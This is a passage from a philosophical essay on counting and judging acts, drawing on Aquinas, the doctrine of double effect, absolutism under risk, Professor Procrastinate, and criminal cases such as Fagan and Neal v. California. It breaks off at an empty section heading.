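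Each version of the test can go wrong. The version for means fails for a *terror bomber*, who kills civilians to frighten an enemy government into surrender. If the government surrendered and the civilians survived, he would have what he wanted and would not bomb them again. But a pilot who merely foresaw the deaths would react in the same way, so the test doesn't distinguish a means from a side effect. Markoč (2016), in *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, replies that this objection fails to distinguish between intending to kill the civilians, intending to use them without harming them, and intending to bomb them without caring whether they die. Markoč argues that only a bomber who intended to kill them would be disappointed if they survived, but admits that this reply assumes people find what they intend attractive for its own sake, even when they intend it as a means. That assumption is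 doubtful, since few people who have a tooth drilled find the drilling itself attractive.

The test for purposes that are enough only together can misclassify a condition for acting as a purpose. In an example of Frances Kamm's that Markoč discusses, a host gives a party so that she and her friends can have fun. She wouldn't give it without the fun, and because she hates cleaning, she also wouldn't give it unless she expected her friends to feel indebted and help her clear up. But she isn't giving the party in order to get help cleaning up after it. *Intentions, motives and the doctrine of double effect* (2010) builds on Kamm's work to distinguish effects that a person intends from effects that only motivate the person to act.

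When each purpose is enough alone, the test can wrongly rule out both. It treats the walker's vanity as a passing thought if he would have walked on in the same way without it. But a man with two sufficient purposes would have walked on with only his vanity or only his devotion, so the test implies that he is walking to church for no purpose at all. It is also a mistake to assume that someone is acting for a purpose because it would have been enough alone. A devout chorister may be greedy enough that he would have come for the fee if he had no faith, but that doesn't show that he is coming for the fee today.

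These tests are therefore useful evidence about someone's purposes, but they don't define what it is to have one.

### Aquinas on two ends at once

Aquinas also argues from nature that a person can have two unrelated purposes at once. In *Whether one can intend two things at the same time*, he notes that the tongue naturally serves both taste and speech, and infers that reason can likewise direct one thing to two ends. Augustine, however, says that nobody can direct his intention to God and to bodily benefits at the same time. Aquinas takes him to mean that nobody can have both as *last* ends, the ends for which a person wants everything else. On this reading, the walker can want both admiration and God's service, but not both as last ends.

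Another of Aquinas's replies bears more directly on counting. In it, he answers the objection that one movement cannot have several destinations in the same direction. He says it can if one destination lies on the way to another, and that reason can also treat several things as one. For example, the right balance of heat and cold contributes to health, and wine and clothing are both forms of wealth, so someone who sets out to get rich can intend both.

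If neither of the walker's purposes would be enough to make him walk on its own, he may have combined them, say as parts of a respectable Sunday. He then has one intention with two parts, so it is natural to count one act. The same is true when he wants admiration as a means, since Aquinas thinks people can will a means and its end in a single movement.

Acts are harder to count when the purposes are independent. Aquinas says that the man can intend both, but not that he performs two acts. His evidence, that people prefer a thing because it serves more purposes, suggests a single choice made for several reasons. But the man might have made two choices, promising God on Monday that he would go to church and deciding on Friday to go to show off a new coat. On Sunday he would then carry out both decisions with one walk.

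If a man walks both to worship God and to show off, and his walk counts as one act, then the act is bad, because one defect is enough to make an act bad. This holds even though he would have walked every step for God alone. He then has no good act, despite being devout throughout, while the original walker, who was vain for half a mile and then devout, has one. We could avoid this result by counting two acts, one of worship and one of showing off, that share all their steps. But Aquinas divided the original walk because the walker's will changed, and this man's will did not.

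### The doctrine of double effect

In the cases so far, only the agent's purposes were good or bad, but the problem is more serious when someone else gets hurt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the main theory about such cases to Aquinas's discussion of self-defence. Aquinas says that one act can have two effects, of which the agent intends only one. Fighting off an attacker, for example, is a single act that can both save the defender's life and kill the attacker. The defender acts lawfully if he intends only to save himself and uses no more force than he needs.

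According to the doctrine that later writers developed, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. Joseph Mangan's version of 1949 has four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The act is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
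3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. There is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

Michael Walzer adds that agents must try to reduce the harm, even at some risk to themselves. The doctrine of double effect doesn't excuse people for every harm they didn't aim at. A doctor who gave a patient with kidney stones a lethal dose of morphine could not defend himself by saying he only meant to stop the pain.

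The usual example contrasts the terror bomber with a tactical bomber, who attacks a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die. Defenders of the doctrine say that only the tactical bomber acts permissibly, even if both kill the same number of people.

It is often hard to say whether a harm is part of the agent's means or only very close to it. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Anscombe thought it nonsense to say that people don't intend the means they take to their ends. Markoč disagrees, and imagines a form of chemotherapy that kills cancer cells only by damaging the patient's organs. The doctor knows that the damage is necessary but, in Markoč's view, need not intend it. Many readers will side with Anscombe. To avoid this dispute, we can consider a bomber who definitely wants people dead.

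### A bomber with two purposes

Suppose a pilot on the just side of a war bombs a munitions factory by pulling a lever once. He wants to stop production. He also wants the families who live beside the factory to die, so that their deaths will terrify the rest of the population into giving up. Either purpose alone would have been enough to make him fly. The factory is important enough to justify the families' deaths if they were only a side effect.

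One possible verdict is that he performs a single wrong act. He breaks Mangan's second condition because he intends the bad effect as well as the good one, and the fact that he would have dropped the bombs anyway doesn't excuse him. This verdict is uncomfortable because a colleague who wanted only to stop production could have dropped the same bombs on the same roof at the same minute and acted permissibly.

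Alternatively, the pilot performs a single permissible act but is a bad man. Destroying the factory justifies the raid no matter who flies it, and his wish to see the families dead bears only on his character.

Or the pilot performs two acts that share a movement, a permissible attack on a factory and an impermissible killing of civilians. This fits the feeling that he did something he was allowed to do and also something monstrous. On Goldman's fine-grained view there are two acts, because destroying a factory and killing its neighbours are different properties. But then the colleague who wanted only to stop production also performs both. To make the second act depend on what the pilot wanted, we have to count acts by what he wills. But he has only one lever, and answering "yes for the first act, no for the second" doesn't settle whether he should pull it. At most it means he should give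 up one of his purposes.

The two-act verdict is more convincing when the second purpose changes what he does. Suppose he could have bombed the factory at any hour and chose the evening, when the families would be at home. His wish to stop production explains the raid but not the hour. The hour was a separate choice, which we can condemn separately. If he would have chosen the same hour, height and bombs for either purpose, he did no part of the raid for terror alone.

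### The objection that intentions concern the agent

Judith Jarvis Thomson defends the verdict that the act is permissible even though the agent is bad. She imagines a pilot who asks whether he may drop his bombs and is told that it depends on what he would intend. In a passage quoted in McMahan's *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (2009), she finds it absurd that the pilot should settle the matter by "looking inward". In her view, he needs to know about the war, the target and the people living near it.

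T. M. Scanlon gives a similar example in his half of *Intention and Permissibility*, which he shares with Jonathan Dancy. A commander describes to the Prime Minister a raid that would destroy a plant, kill civilians, and probably undermine public support for the war. If the commander asks whether the raid is permissible, the Prime Minister would not reply that it depends on whether the commander intends the deaths.

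Scanlon also discusses Thomson's example of a doctor who dislikes a dying patient. The patient is in great pain and wants a drug that will relieve it but will also kill him. The doctor gives him the drug, relishing the thought of his death. The doctor's pleasure is a serious moral fault, but it would be strange to make the patient wait in pain until a kinder doctor came on duty.

If intentions don't decide what is permissible, critics of double effect need another explanation of why terror bombing is wrong. Scanlon argues that deadly force in war is justified only if it has a military objective, care is taken to limit civilian deaths, and the losses are proportionate to the objective. Frightening a population by killing civilians isn't a military objective in this sense, even if it would shorten the war, so a terror raid has no justification. On Scanlon's view, a raid that destroys a plant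 and also kills enough people to demoralise the country is permissible only if it would be permissible as a raid on the plant alone.

On this view, our pilot may drop his bombs, because destroying the factory is enough to justify the deaths. If the factory were less important, and the deaths seemed worth causing only when we added the military advantage of terror, neither he nor the colleague who wants only to stop production would be permitted to drop them. The answer is the same for both pilots in each case because it depends on the reasons for the raid, not on which of them motivates the pilot.

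Scanlon thinks people go wrong because they use moral principles both to decide what to do and to criticise afterwards how someone decided. Suppose a man breaks a promise for profit. A critic may fairly say that he was wrong to treat profit as a good enough reason. But breaking the promise was wrong because he had promised. Similarly, a terror bomber reasons badly when he treats terror as a justification, but the raid is wrong because nothing justifies it.

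Scanlon allows that intentions can affect what someone may do, at least indirectly. If a friend lets you describe your election strategy while secretly planning to run for the same post, she wrongs you because she lets you go on confiding in her under a false impression. Scanlon leaves open whether intention might matter in a more basic way in some other case.

The argument relies heavily on how odd certain replies sound, which is weak evidence. Markoč agrees with the conclusion but thinks that this and the other prominent arguments for it fail. For Markoč, the best evidence is that nobody has satisfactorily explained why an agent's intention should make an otherwise permissible act wrong. The philosopher Uwe Steinhoff makes a related complaint. Moschella reports that Steinhoff believes the standard pairs of cases differ in more than the agent's intention, and that he sees no difference in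 permissibility when everything else is the same. The two-purpose pilot and his colleague are a pair of that kind.

### How defenders of double effect reply

McMahan argues that the agent's own intention matters. A pilot who wants to know whether he may drop his bombs needn't inspect his mind, since he usually hasn't settled on an intention yet. But a terror bomber already knows why he wants to drop them and can ask whether he may do it *for that reason*, and McMahan answers that he may not.

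Thomson offers a case meant to make this answer look foolish. Alfred wants his wife dead and buys what he thinks is poison, but it is actually the only cure for her illness. Surely, Thomson suggests, he may give it to her. McMahan replies that he may give it to her with an acceptable intention, but not with the intention of killing her. Scanlon objects to this kind of reply on the grounds that people can't choose what to see as a reason. McMahan answers that they can deliberate about which reasons are acceptable and decide to act on those.

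The two-purpose pilot can follow such advice more easily than Alfred can. As long as Alfred believes the medicine is poison, he has no decent reason to give it to his wife. The pilot already has a decent reason to fly and only has to stop acting on the other one. If he had needed both purposes to fly, he would have stayed behind after giving up the bad one. But the decent purpose is enough on its own, so he would still fly the mission and drop the bombs, and nobody watching could tell that he had taken the advice.

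Suppose a commander can send one of two pilots to bomb a target. One would fly for the right reason but is incompetent and would probably be shot down. The other is skilled but would bomb the target only to kill the children in the hospital next door. McMahan says the commander may send the skilled pilot, although that pilot will act impermissibly. This makes McMahan's view less strange, because he and Scanlon can agree that the bombs should fall and that the pilot is at fault, and still disagree about whether the fault makes the pilot's act wrong.

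Warren Quinn tried to explain why intention matters morally by arguing that people's rights protect them more strongly against intended harms than against merely foreseen ones. In *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Reibetanz (1998) replies that people can perform some apparently permissible acts for the reasons Quinn finds objectionable. If acting for those reasons always makes an act wrong, the doctrine condemns acts it was supposed to permit, apparently including the raid on the factory.

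A more moderate version of the doctrine avoids some of this pressure. In *Degrees of Double Effect*, Wedgwood (2009) gives up absolute prohibitions and holds only that, other things equal, it is worse to cause something bad by carrying out an intention to cause it than to cause it while merely foreseeing it. He also argues that Thomson's and Scanlon's objections rest on misinterpretations of the doctrine. On this version, the case against the two-purpose pilot's raid is stronger than the case against his colleague's. If the factory is important enough, presumably both may fly. Their intentions would affect what they may do only when the factory barely justifies the deaths, in which case the colleague could go ahead but the two-purpose pilot could not.

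FitzPatrick's *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility* (2003) makes a larger concession by applying the doctrine of double effect to types of act rather than to the particular agent's state of mind. A raid is permissible if someone could carry it out for a good enough end without intending anything illicit as a means. Terror raids fail this test because the only justification for them requires the pilot to aim at civilian deaths. A raid on an important factory passes, even if the pilot who flies it wants the civilians dead. So FitzPatrick keeps double effect but agrees with Scanlon's verdict on the two-purpose pilot.

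Frugé (2019), in *Possible intentions and the doctrine of double effect*, argues that this leads to a contradiction. If a raid is permissible because someone could fly it with a good intention, it should also be impermissible because someone could fly it with a bad one. FitzPatrick can answer this well by saying that one sound justification is enough. A bad reason for a raid doesn't cancel a good one, just as a bad argument for a true conclusion doesn't make the conclusion false. If the mere possibility of a bad intention made an act wrong, almost every act would be wrong, including posting a letter. But defending double effect this way means giving up the claim that the pilot's own intention affects whether he may drop the bombs, which is the claim that Thomson and Scanlon attacked.

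### What changes when the intention changes

Suppose the pilot takes off wanting only to stop production. Halfway to the target, he begins to want the families dead too, and flies on partly for that reason. On McMahan's view, he then begins to act impermissibly, although his course and speed stay the same. On Scanlon's and FitzPatrick's views, the raid was permissible when he took off and still is, so he doesn't have to turn back, though we can blame him for what he now wants.

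If Scanlon is right, a change of intention doesn't show that the agent needs a new permission. The man who set out for church from vanity and became devout on the way was free to walk there throughout, and his change of heart affected only how well we should think of him. Aquinas could still count two moral acts when assigning praise and blame, but there is no reason to divide the walk if we only want to know whether the man was allowed to take it.

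Other people may still have good reason to care when an agent's intention changes. Markoč distinguishes what makes an act wrong in itself from what matters only as a sign of something else, as a vicious character may be a sign of harm to come. Suppose the pilot hears over the radio that the factory has closed and the machines are gone. He would turn round if he still wanted only to stop production, but now that he also wants the families dead, he may fly on. A commander who learned that the pilot's intention had changed would therefore have a reason to call him back before the news came through, even if the raid was still permissible then.

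## Does the verdict depend on how long a stretch is judged?

The commander deciding whether to recall the two-purpose pilot has to consider what the pilot will do at the end of the flight. John Stuart Mill thought that people judging an act sometimes have to look ahead in the same way. In *Utilitarianism*, he wrote that someone who saves another person from drowning does right whether he acts from duty or hopes to be paid. A clergyman, J. Llewellyn Davies, objected with the case of a tyrant whose enemy jumps into the sea to escape him. The tyrant pulls the man out only to torture him. Davies doubted that calling this rescue morally right would help anyone think clearly.

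Mill replied in a note to an early edition of the book that the tyrant differs from an ordinary rescuer in his act as well as his motive, because the rescue is "only the necessary first step of an act far more atrocious" than leaving the man to drown. Mill distinguishes intention, what the agent wills to do, from motive, the feeling that makes him will it. He holds that the morality of an action depends entirely on the intention. A motive that makes no difference to what the agent does affects only our opinion of the agent.

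Davies had also asked about a man who betrays a friend's trust because keeping it would fatally injure the friend. He wanted to know whether a utilitarian must call this as much a crime as a betrayal from the meanest motive. Mill doesn't discuss the example in his note, but his distinction would apply to it, because a man who breaks his word to save his friend's life wills something different from a man who breaks it to ruin him.

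Mill judges the tyrant on a longer stretch of conduct than the rescue alone. Up to the moment the man is on deck, the tyrant has done what a lifeguard does, but if we include what happens in the dungeon, he has carried out a torture that began with a rescue. A sailor who hauls on the same rope without knowing about the dungeon has only rescued a man, so the tyrant's plan makes the rescue and the torture one act.

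Mill doesn't discuss a tyrant who relents. Suppose that once the man is on deck, the tyrant takes pity on him and puts him ashore. The larger act never happens, and the man is alive and free, which is the best result by utilitarian standards. Yet if morality depends on what the agent willed, the tyrant was acting atrociously when he threw the rope. Mill could say that the tyrant began an atrocious act and abandoned it, just as the church walker began a walk for admiration and never finished it. That seems right about the tyrant, but it is strange for a utilitarian to call throwing a drowning man a rope the beginning of an atrocious act.

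### Two skiers

The tyrant's plan plainly joins the rescue to the torture, but it is less clear whether other pairs of deeds belong together. For some moral theories, the answer can decide whether a person may kill. An *absolutist* holds that some kinds of act, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong whatever the consequences. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, ask how such a rule applies to someone who can't be sure which kind of act she would be performing. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him. This absolutist allows the shot if he means to kill them, because it is defence against an aggressor, but forbids it if he has no idea what he is doing, because he is then innocent.

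Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers when an absolutist should forbid the shot. If any chance that the skier is innocent were enough to forbid it, almost everything would be forbidden, since almost any act has some tiny chance of breaking some rule. A rule that applied only when his innocence was certain would be useless, because hardly anything is certain. The remaining option is to forbid the shot when the probability that he is innocent exceeds some threshold.

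Suppose the shooter may fire only if the probability that her target is an aggressor is at least 0.95. A second skier, on another slope, is about to bury ten other people. Each skier has a 0.96 probability of being an aggressor, independently of the other.

| Whom she shoots | Probability that everyone she shoots is an aggressor | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| The skier on the left | 0.96 | Yes |
| The skier on the right | 0.96 | Yes |
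| Both skiers | 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.9216 | No |

She may take each shot when it is judged alone, but she may not shoot both skiers. The figures are illustrative, since any threshold short of certainty will produce some pair like this. The conflict depends on the skiers being independent. If they are brothers who either plotted together or got lost together, the probability that both are aggressors is 0.96, and the pair of shots is permissible. If they are strangers, the conflict gets worse as their number grows. For a hundred shots to be permissible as a group, each skier would have to be an aggressor with a probability of about 0.9995.

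If she instead used one explosive charge to stop both skiers, the chance of killing at least one innocent person would be 7.84%, the same as with two rifle shots. Setting off the charge is a single act on most ways of counting, so the threshold rule forbids it, but the rule allows her to fire both shots if she considers them one at a time. It is hard to believe that whether she may stop the skiers depends on which weapon she uses.

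The threshold rule violates a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong": if it is appropriate to do A whether or not you do B, and appropriate to do B whether or not you do A, then it is appropriate to do both. The words "whether or not" are essential. Susan can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but if she cuts both, it will explode. She may therefore cut either wire but not both. This isn't paradoxical, because cutting one wire changes what happens when she cuts the other. The skier case is different because shooting one skier doesn't affect the other.

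### Replies to the two-skier problem

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, defend the threshold by asking what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can complain that he faces a 4% chance of dying while innocent. Nobody faces the 7.84% chance, because the two skiers are not a combined person who could complain of it. The shooter may therefore shoot both.

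This reply is principled, but it relies on counting people rather than acts. Whether the shooter uses two bullets or one charge makes no difference, since each skier's complaint is the same either way. Huemer points out that the problem returns when both risks fall on one person, who then faces the combined risk.

Huemer also thinks counting complaints gives absurd results in war. Suppose the threshold is a 10% risk of killing any particular innocent person. A soldier could end a war by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being a non-combatant. Or he could let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. Each inhabitant of the ten cities faces only a 10% risk, so the rule forbids shooting the brother but can permit destroying the city.

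An absolutist could instead apply the threshold to everything the agent does in sequence, so that the shooter may fire her second shot only if she hasn't fired her first. Huemer answers with criminal trials. Suppose the threshold is 5% and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of that, or one in twenty thousand. Over a million convictions close to that limit, we should still expect about fifty mistakes, so the absolutist would have to abolish the courts. Adding up each juror's risks separately doesn't help much. A juror who had already voted to convict someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need 99% certainty in her next trial, while a new juror beside her needed only 95%.

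Huemer's own solution gives up absolute prohibitions. If killing an innocent person counts against an act with finite weight W, a probability p of killing one counts against it with weight p × W. Each shot then has 0.04W against it and ten lives in its favour. The pair has 0.08W against it and twenty lives in its favour (assuming that killing two innocent people is twice as bad as killing one). Both amounts have doubled, so if each shot is justified, the pair is too. Huemer doesn't need a way of counting acts, because the total is the same however we divide it. But his solution implies that a large enough benefit could justify knowingly punishing an innocent person. Lazar (2019) thinks absolutists need not accept this, and argues that they can answer their critics on risk with orthodox expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty.

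Of these critics and defenders, only Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, gives a reply based on a view about acts. On this view, moral rules apply to kinds of intentional act, and killing someone, endangering someone and exposing someone to a trivial risk differ in kind, not just in probability. What an agent knows helps to determine which of these acts she can perform. She may shoot each skier if she knows that each is an aggressor; otherwise the prohibition applies, with no probabilities to multiply.

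Tenenbaum admits that a similar problem remains. A soldier may know each time she fires that her target is an aggressor, and also know that in a long enough war she will eventually kill a civilian by mistake. Tenenbaum accepts that each act in a series can be permissible even though the whole series is not.

In the most persuasive example, an office worker takes his dog to work, where one colleague is seriously allergic to dogs. She will have a reaction only if she gets stuck in a lift with the dog, which is very unlikely on any one trip, so it is permissible for him to bring it. He then becomes the lift operator and rides up and down with the dog all day. No single trip is more dangerous than before, but if his colleague falls ill, he can no longer call it a tragic coincidence, because unlike an occasional passenger, he took a job that keeps him and the dog in the lift all day.

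Only some series are a new kind of act. Tenenbaum imagines someone who knows that he must not fire at Mary with a revolver that has bullets in four of its six chambers, and asks whether he may instead fire six revolvers at her with one bullet in each. The risk of shooting her is about 67% either way, and he plainly may not do either. By contrast, setting up a system of criminal courts is essentially different from conducting a trial, as declaring war is from fighting a battle, because people do these things for different ends. An agent who knows that he will perform the whole series can't escape judgement by considering each trip or shot separately.

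This reason for counting a series as a further act doesn't depend on the verdict we want, but it is incomplete because Tenenbaum gives examples of essential difference rather than a test for it. The reasoning about the revolvers implies that two rifle shots a second apart should get the same verdict as one explosive charge. The verdict is less clear if the second skier appears a week later, when the shooter had thought she was finished.

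### Professor Procrastinate

The length of the stretch can matter even when the facts are not in doubt. Holly Smith devised the standard example in 1978, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter gave a well-known version in 1986. A journal asks Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person to write the review and has the time. It would be best if he accepted and wrote it. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it, although nothing would prevent him. That would be the worst outcome, because nobody would review the book. If he declines, somebody less suitable will review it.

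Suppose accepting and writing is worth 10, declining is worth 6, and accepting and not writing is worth 0. If we judge his acceptance alone, by what would follow from it, accepting is worth 0 and declining 6, so he ought to decline. If we judge the longer stretch, accepting and writing is worth 10, so he ought to accept and write. Jackson and Pargetter endorse both verdicts, so they reject the rule that a person who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them.

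Procrastinate can't both decline and accept, so this looks like a contradiction. Jackson and Pargetter reply, in a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), that he can still do everything he ought to do. He ought to decline only because he would not write the review if he accepted. If he did accept and write it, he would have had no duty to decline. They also say, in a passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), that the stretch to judge depends on exactly which question we want to answer.

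That is reasonable as a claim about questions, but it lets verdicts vary with how we list someone's alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who can go to work, which would be best, gamble at home, which would be worse, or kill someone at home. If he didn't gamble, he would kill someone. He ought to gamble when we compare gambling with not gambling, but he ought to go to work when we compare all three options, even though his situation is the same.

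*Possibilists* avoid this by judging every act as part of the best life the agent could lead from then on. On this view, Procrastinate ought to accept, because accepting belongs to the best series of acts open to him. A lifetime is about as long a stretch as anyone could propose, and it gives one answer, but that answer is hard to accept when we know what will happen. In Smith's original version, a graduate student needs comments on a paper before a job talk. If Procrastinate agrees and does nothing, the student gets no job, but if he declines, the student gets a second-rate one. Possibilists reply that Procrastinate ought to agree and send comments, but that given that he won't send any, he ought to decline. This is sensible advice, but it again gives him two instructions, one of them conditional.

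### The largest option under present control

Portmore (2016), in *Maximalism vs. Omnism about Permissibility*, proposes judging a shorter stretch than a lifetime. One option *entails* another if the agent can't take the first without taking the second, as nobody can bake a pumpkin pie without baking a pie. A *maximal* option is so fully specified that no other option entails it, except perhaps one that is morally equivalent. Portmore judges only maximal options directly. A less specific option is permissible if, and only if, some permissible option entails it. So baking a pie is permissible because some way of baking one is permissible, even though other ways would poison the guests.

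In one of Portmore's examples, the parts of the larger option happen at the same time. Dr Singh can cure a patient by injecting drug A with her right hand and drug B with her left. Either drug alone will kill him, and if he gets neither, he will be in pain for the rest of his life. She has a grudge against him and is going to give him only one. If we judge each injection by what would happen if she gave it, each is wrong, because she would not give the other. Yet she ought to inject both. Portmore judges the pair first and concludes that each injection is permissible because it is part of the cure.

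The verdict then depends on what the agent's options are. In *What Are Our Options?*, Portmore limits them to the acts, or sets of acts, that the agent can secure at the time. For example, a golfer might know that an evil demon will kill everyone if he slices his next shot and reward everyone slightly if he doesn't. He slices about half his shots, whatever he tries to do. Hitting the ball straight would be best, but it isn't one of his options because he can't secure it, so he ought not to play the shot.

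Procrastinate's case is under-described because it doesn't specify whether he would write the review if he firmly resolved now to do so. If he would, accepting and writing is under his present control, and he ought to accept, make the resolution and write. If no resolution he makes today would have any effect when the book arrives, he has no present control over whether he writes, and he ought to decline. Either way, accepting gets only one verdict, which agrees with the verdict on the longer stretch.

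Mill's tyrant faces choices with the same structure. It would be best to rescue his enemy and let him go, worse to leave him in the sea, and worst of all (if Mill is right) to rescue him and torture him. Jackson and Pargetter's method implies both that he ought not to rescue the man, because torture would follow, and that he ought to rescue him and let him go. On Portmore's view, a tyrant who could now resolve to be merciful ought to pull his enemy out, but may not do so in order to torture him. This seems better than condemning the rescue along with the torture. A bystander should help to get the man on deck and then try to prevent the torture.

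On Portmore's proposal, someone so lazy that no resolution would hold has no duty to accept the review, while a slightly more reliable colleague does. Possibilists complain that views like this excuse people too easily because of their bad characters. Portmore can reply that if the lazy man foolishly accepts and the book arrives, writing the review is then under his control, and he ought to write it. The verdict changes because his options have changed over time.

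The proposal is also more useful for deciding how to act than for counting acts afterwards. Portmore includes forming intentions among a person's options, so the church walker's best option at his front door is to walk to church devoutly all the way. This implies that he may walk to church and ought not to do it out of vanity, but it leaves open whether he performed one act or two.

### Regrouping the same conduct

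Suppose we hold fixed everything the shooter does, knows and intends, everything she could have done instead, and everything that results. The only thing left to decide is whether to count her shooting of the two men as one act or two. That choice should not affect whether her conduct was permissible. Otherwise she could make it permissible by describing that minute as two acts, and her accuser could make it impermissible by describing it as one.

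This requirement still allows a series to have a different moral status from its parts. If the second skier waves for help after the first shot, the shooter has learned something, and her second shot needs a fresh justification. If the office worker accepts a job while in the lift, he has made a new commitment. These new facts about what people know or decide would matter even if nobody counted the actions.

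A threshold that applies to each act separately fails the requirement unless something else fixes the number of acts, and so does Aquinas's rule that a single defect makes an act bad. A woman might write cheques to ten charities one evening, nine out of kindness and one to impress a neighbour on that charity's board. The rule condemns all her giving if it was one act, but only the one cheque if she performed ten. Aquinas can answer that her choices fix the number. He then needs a way to tell whether she chose once, when she took out her chequebook, or ten times, and he can't decide this by asking which answer would be fairer to her.

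Huemer's sums and the complaints that Aboodi, Borer and Enoch count would be the same however we divided her evening. Portmore lets the number of acts vary but always starts judgement from what she could control when she picked up her pen. On that approach, she was free to write all ten cheques but should have written the tenth for a better reason.

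## How do criminal courts decide whether conduct was one act?

If a woman forges ten cheques in one evening, a judge may have to decide how many acts she performed, because the answer can add years to her sentence. Rulings like this are evidence about which tests people can apply to messy facts when lawyers on both sides are looking for weak points. They are not moral verdicts, because courts count acts for legal purposes, such as keeping punishment in proportion to guilt. A ruling that someone performed one act therefore doesn't show that the person did only one thing wrong.

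### The wheel on the constable's foot

In August 1967 a London police constable, David Morris, told a driver called Vincent Fagan to park at the kerb. Fagan stopped too far out, so Morris stood in front of the car and pointed to the exact spot. Fagan drove forward and stopped with a front wheel on Morris's left foot. Morris said, "Get off, you are on my foot!" Fagan swore at him and told him he could wait. The engine stopped running. Morris repeated himself several times before Fagan slowly turned on the ignition and reversed. Morris said the wheel was on his foot for twenty-five seconds. It left his big toe swollen and slightly bruised.

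Magistrates convicted Fagan of assaulting a constable. The justices who heard his first appeal couldn't tell whether he had driven onto the constable's foot deliberately or by accident, but they were sure that he had deliberately left the wheel there. An assault requires the outward conduct, or *actus reus*, and the guilty state of mind, or *mens rea*, at the same time. Fagan's lawyer argued that the conduct was over when the wheel came to rest, before Fagan had any guilty intention, and that afterwards he had merely failed to move the car.

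Watson (2020) reprints the law report in *Criminal Law (Law Moderations) Preparatory work* and asks students about to start criminal law at Oxford whether they can find flaws in either judge's reasoning. Two of the three High Court judges upheld Fagan's conviction. Mr Justice James, who wrote the main judgment, accepted that a mere omission cannot be an assault, so he had to find an act that was still going on. He distinguished completed acts, whose results may continue, from acts that are still continuing. If a motorist accidentally runs someone over and then drives off, hoping the victim will suffer, the running over is complete and the later wish can't turn it into an assault. James thought Fagan was more like a man who steps on someone's toe and stays there. Fagan sat in the car, switched off the ignition, kept the wheel where it was and said that Morris could wait. James concluded that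 Fagan's act began without guilt and became criminal when he formed the intention.

James treated Fagan's act much as Ockham treats a man's walk to church, which stays one act while its moral quality changes. The comparison holds only if Fagan's act lasted until he formed the guilty intention.

Mr Justice Bridge agreed with these principles but not with their application. He asked what Fagan did after the wheel came to rest, and answered "precisely nothing". The car stayed on the foot by its own weight. He thought it irrelevant that Fagan was sitting in it, because Morris would have been no better off if Fagan had got out and left the ignition on. Bridge accepted that a man who deliberately keeps his foot on another man's toe commits an assault, but thought that Fagan had only "allowed" the wheel to remain, as the justices had put it. He would have quashed the conviction, although he thought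 Fagan had behaved disgracefully.

Bridge's distinction is less secure than it looks, because standing on a toe takes no more effort than sitting in a parked car, and in both cases weight provides the force. But James's reasoning also has an awkward consequence. He relied on Fagan's body being in contact with Morris through the car. If Fagan had walked away and left the wheel on Morris's foot, that contact would have ended. On James's reasoning, the assault would have ended too, which is strange because walking away would have been worse than staying.

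The prosecution had suggested that someone who accidentally parks on a foot might have a duty to move, and that breaking this duty is itself an assault. The court left the suggestion undecided. Had the court accepted it, there would have been no need to ask whether Fagan's act was still going on, because the offence would have been his failure to move the car once he knew where the wheel was. Everyone who condemns Fagan does so for the same few seconds, whether they call his conduct an act or a failure to act. The court had to look for a continuing act only because the law of assault required an act.

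### One objective, one punishment

Since 1872, section 654 of the California Penal Code has barred courts from punishing a single act under more than one provision, even if the act breaks several laws. California courts have therefore had to count acts, although the legislature did not define "act".

The most influential interpretation came from the California Supreme Court's *Neal v. State of California* (1960). Neal had thrown gasoline into the bedroom of a married couple, the Raymonds, and set it alight because he believed Mr Raymond had alienated the affections of Neal's wife. The fire severely burned both of them. When the court heard his case, Neal was serving sentences for arson and two attempted murders.

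Justice Roger Traynor, writing for the majority, observed that few crimes consist of a single physical act. He held that whether a course of conduct divides into several acts depends on "the intent and objective of the actor". If all the offences served one objective, the court could punish only one of them. Neal started the fire to kill, so he could not receive a separate punishment for arson. Likewise, a robber who knocks his victim out with a baseball bat and then takes the victim's valuables gets one punishment, but if he hits the victim after the robbery is over, he can get two. Aquinas's example of a patient who wills the medicine and the health in one movement has the same structure as the single-objective cases.

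Traynor nevertheless allowed two punishments for the attempted murders, reasoning that trying to kill two people is more culpable than trying to kill one, and that endangering a planeload of passengers is worse still. This is sensible as a view about punishment, but it doesn't follow from the objective test. If killing the couple counted as one objective when the court ruled out separate punishment for the arson, it is hard to see why it counted as two when the court considered the victims. Slater settled a similar question about the anarchist's bomb by asking how the anarchist thought of his victims, whereas Traynor relied on the number of people the violence threatened.

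Critics objected that the test rewards planning. In *People v. Latimer* (1993), the California Supreme Court recalled Justice Schauer's warning that a clever criminal could include extortion, forgery, kidnapping and murder in a single plan to enjoy his victim's money. Schauer predicted "a bargain era for criminals". Latimer had driven a woman into the desert and raped her. The court said she would be astonished to learn that the kidnapping and the rape were the same act, and admitted that it might have chosen a different rule if the question had been new. It kept Neal's test because the legislature had been writing sentencing laws around it for thirty years, so the test's survival is weak evidence that it counts acts well.

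### How broad is an objective?

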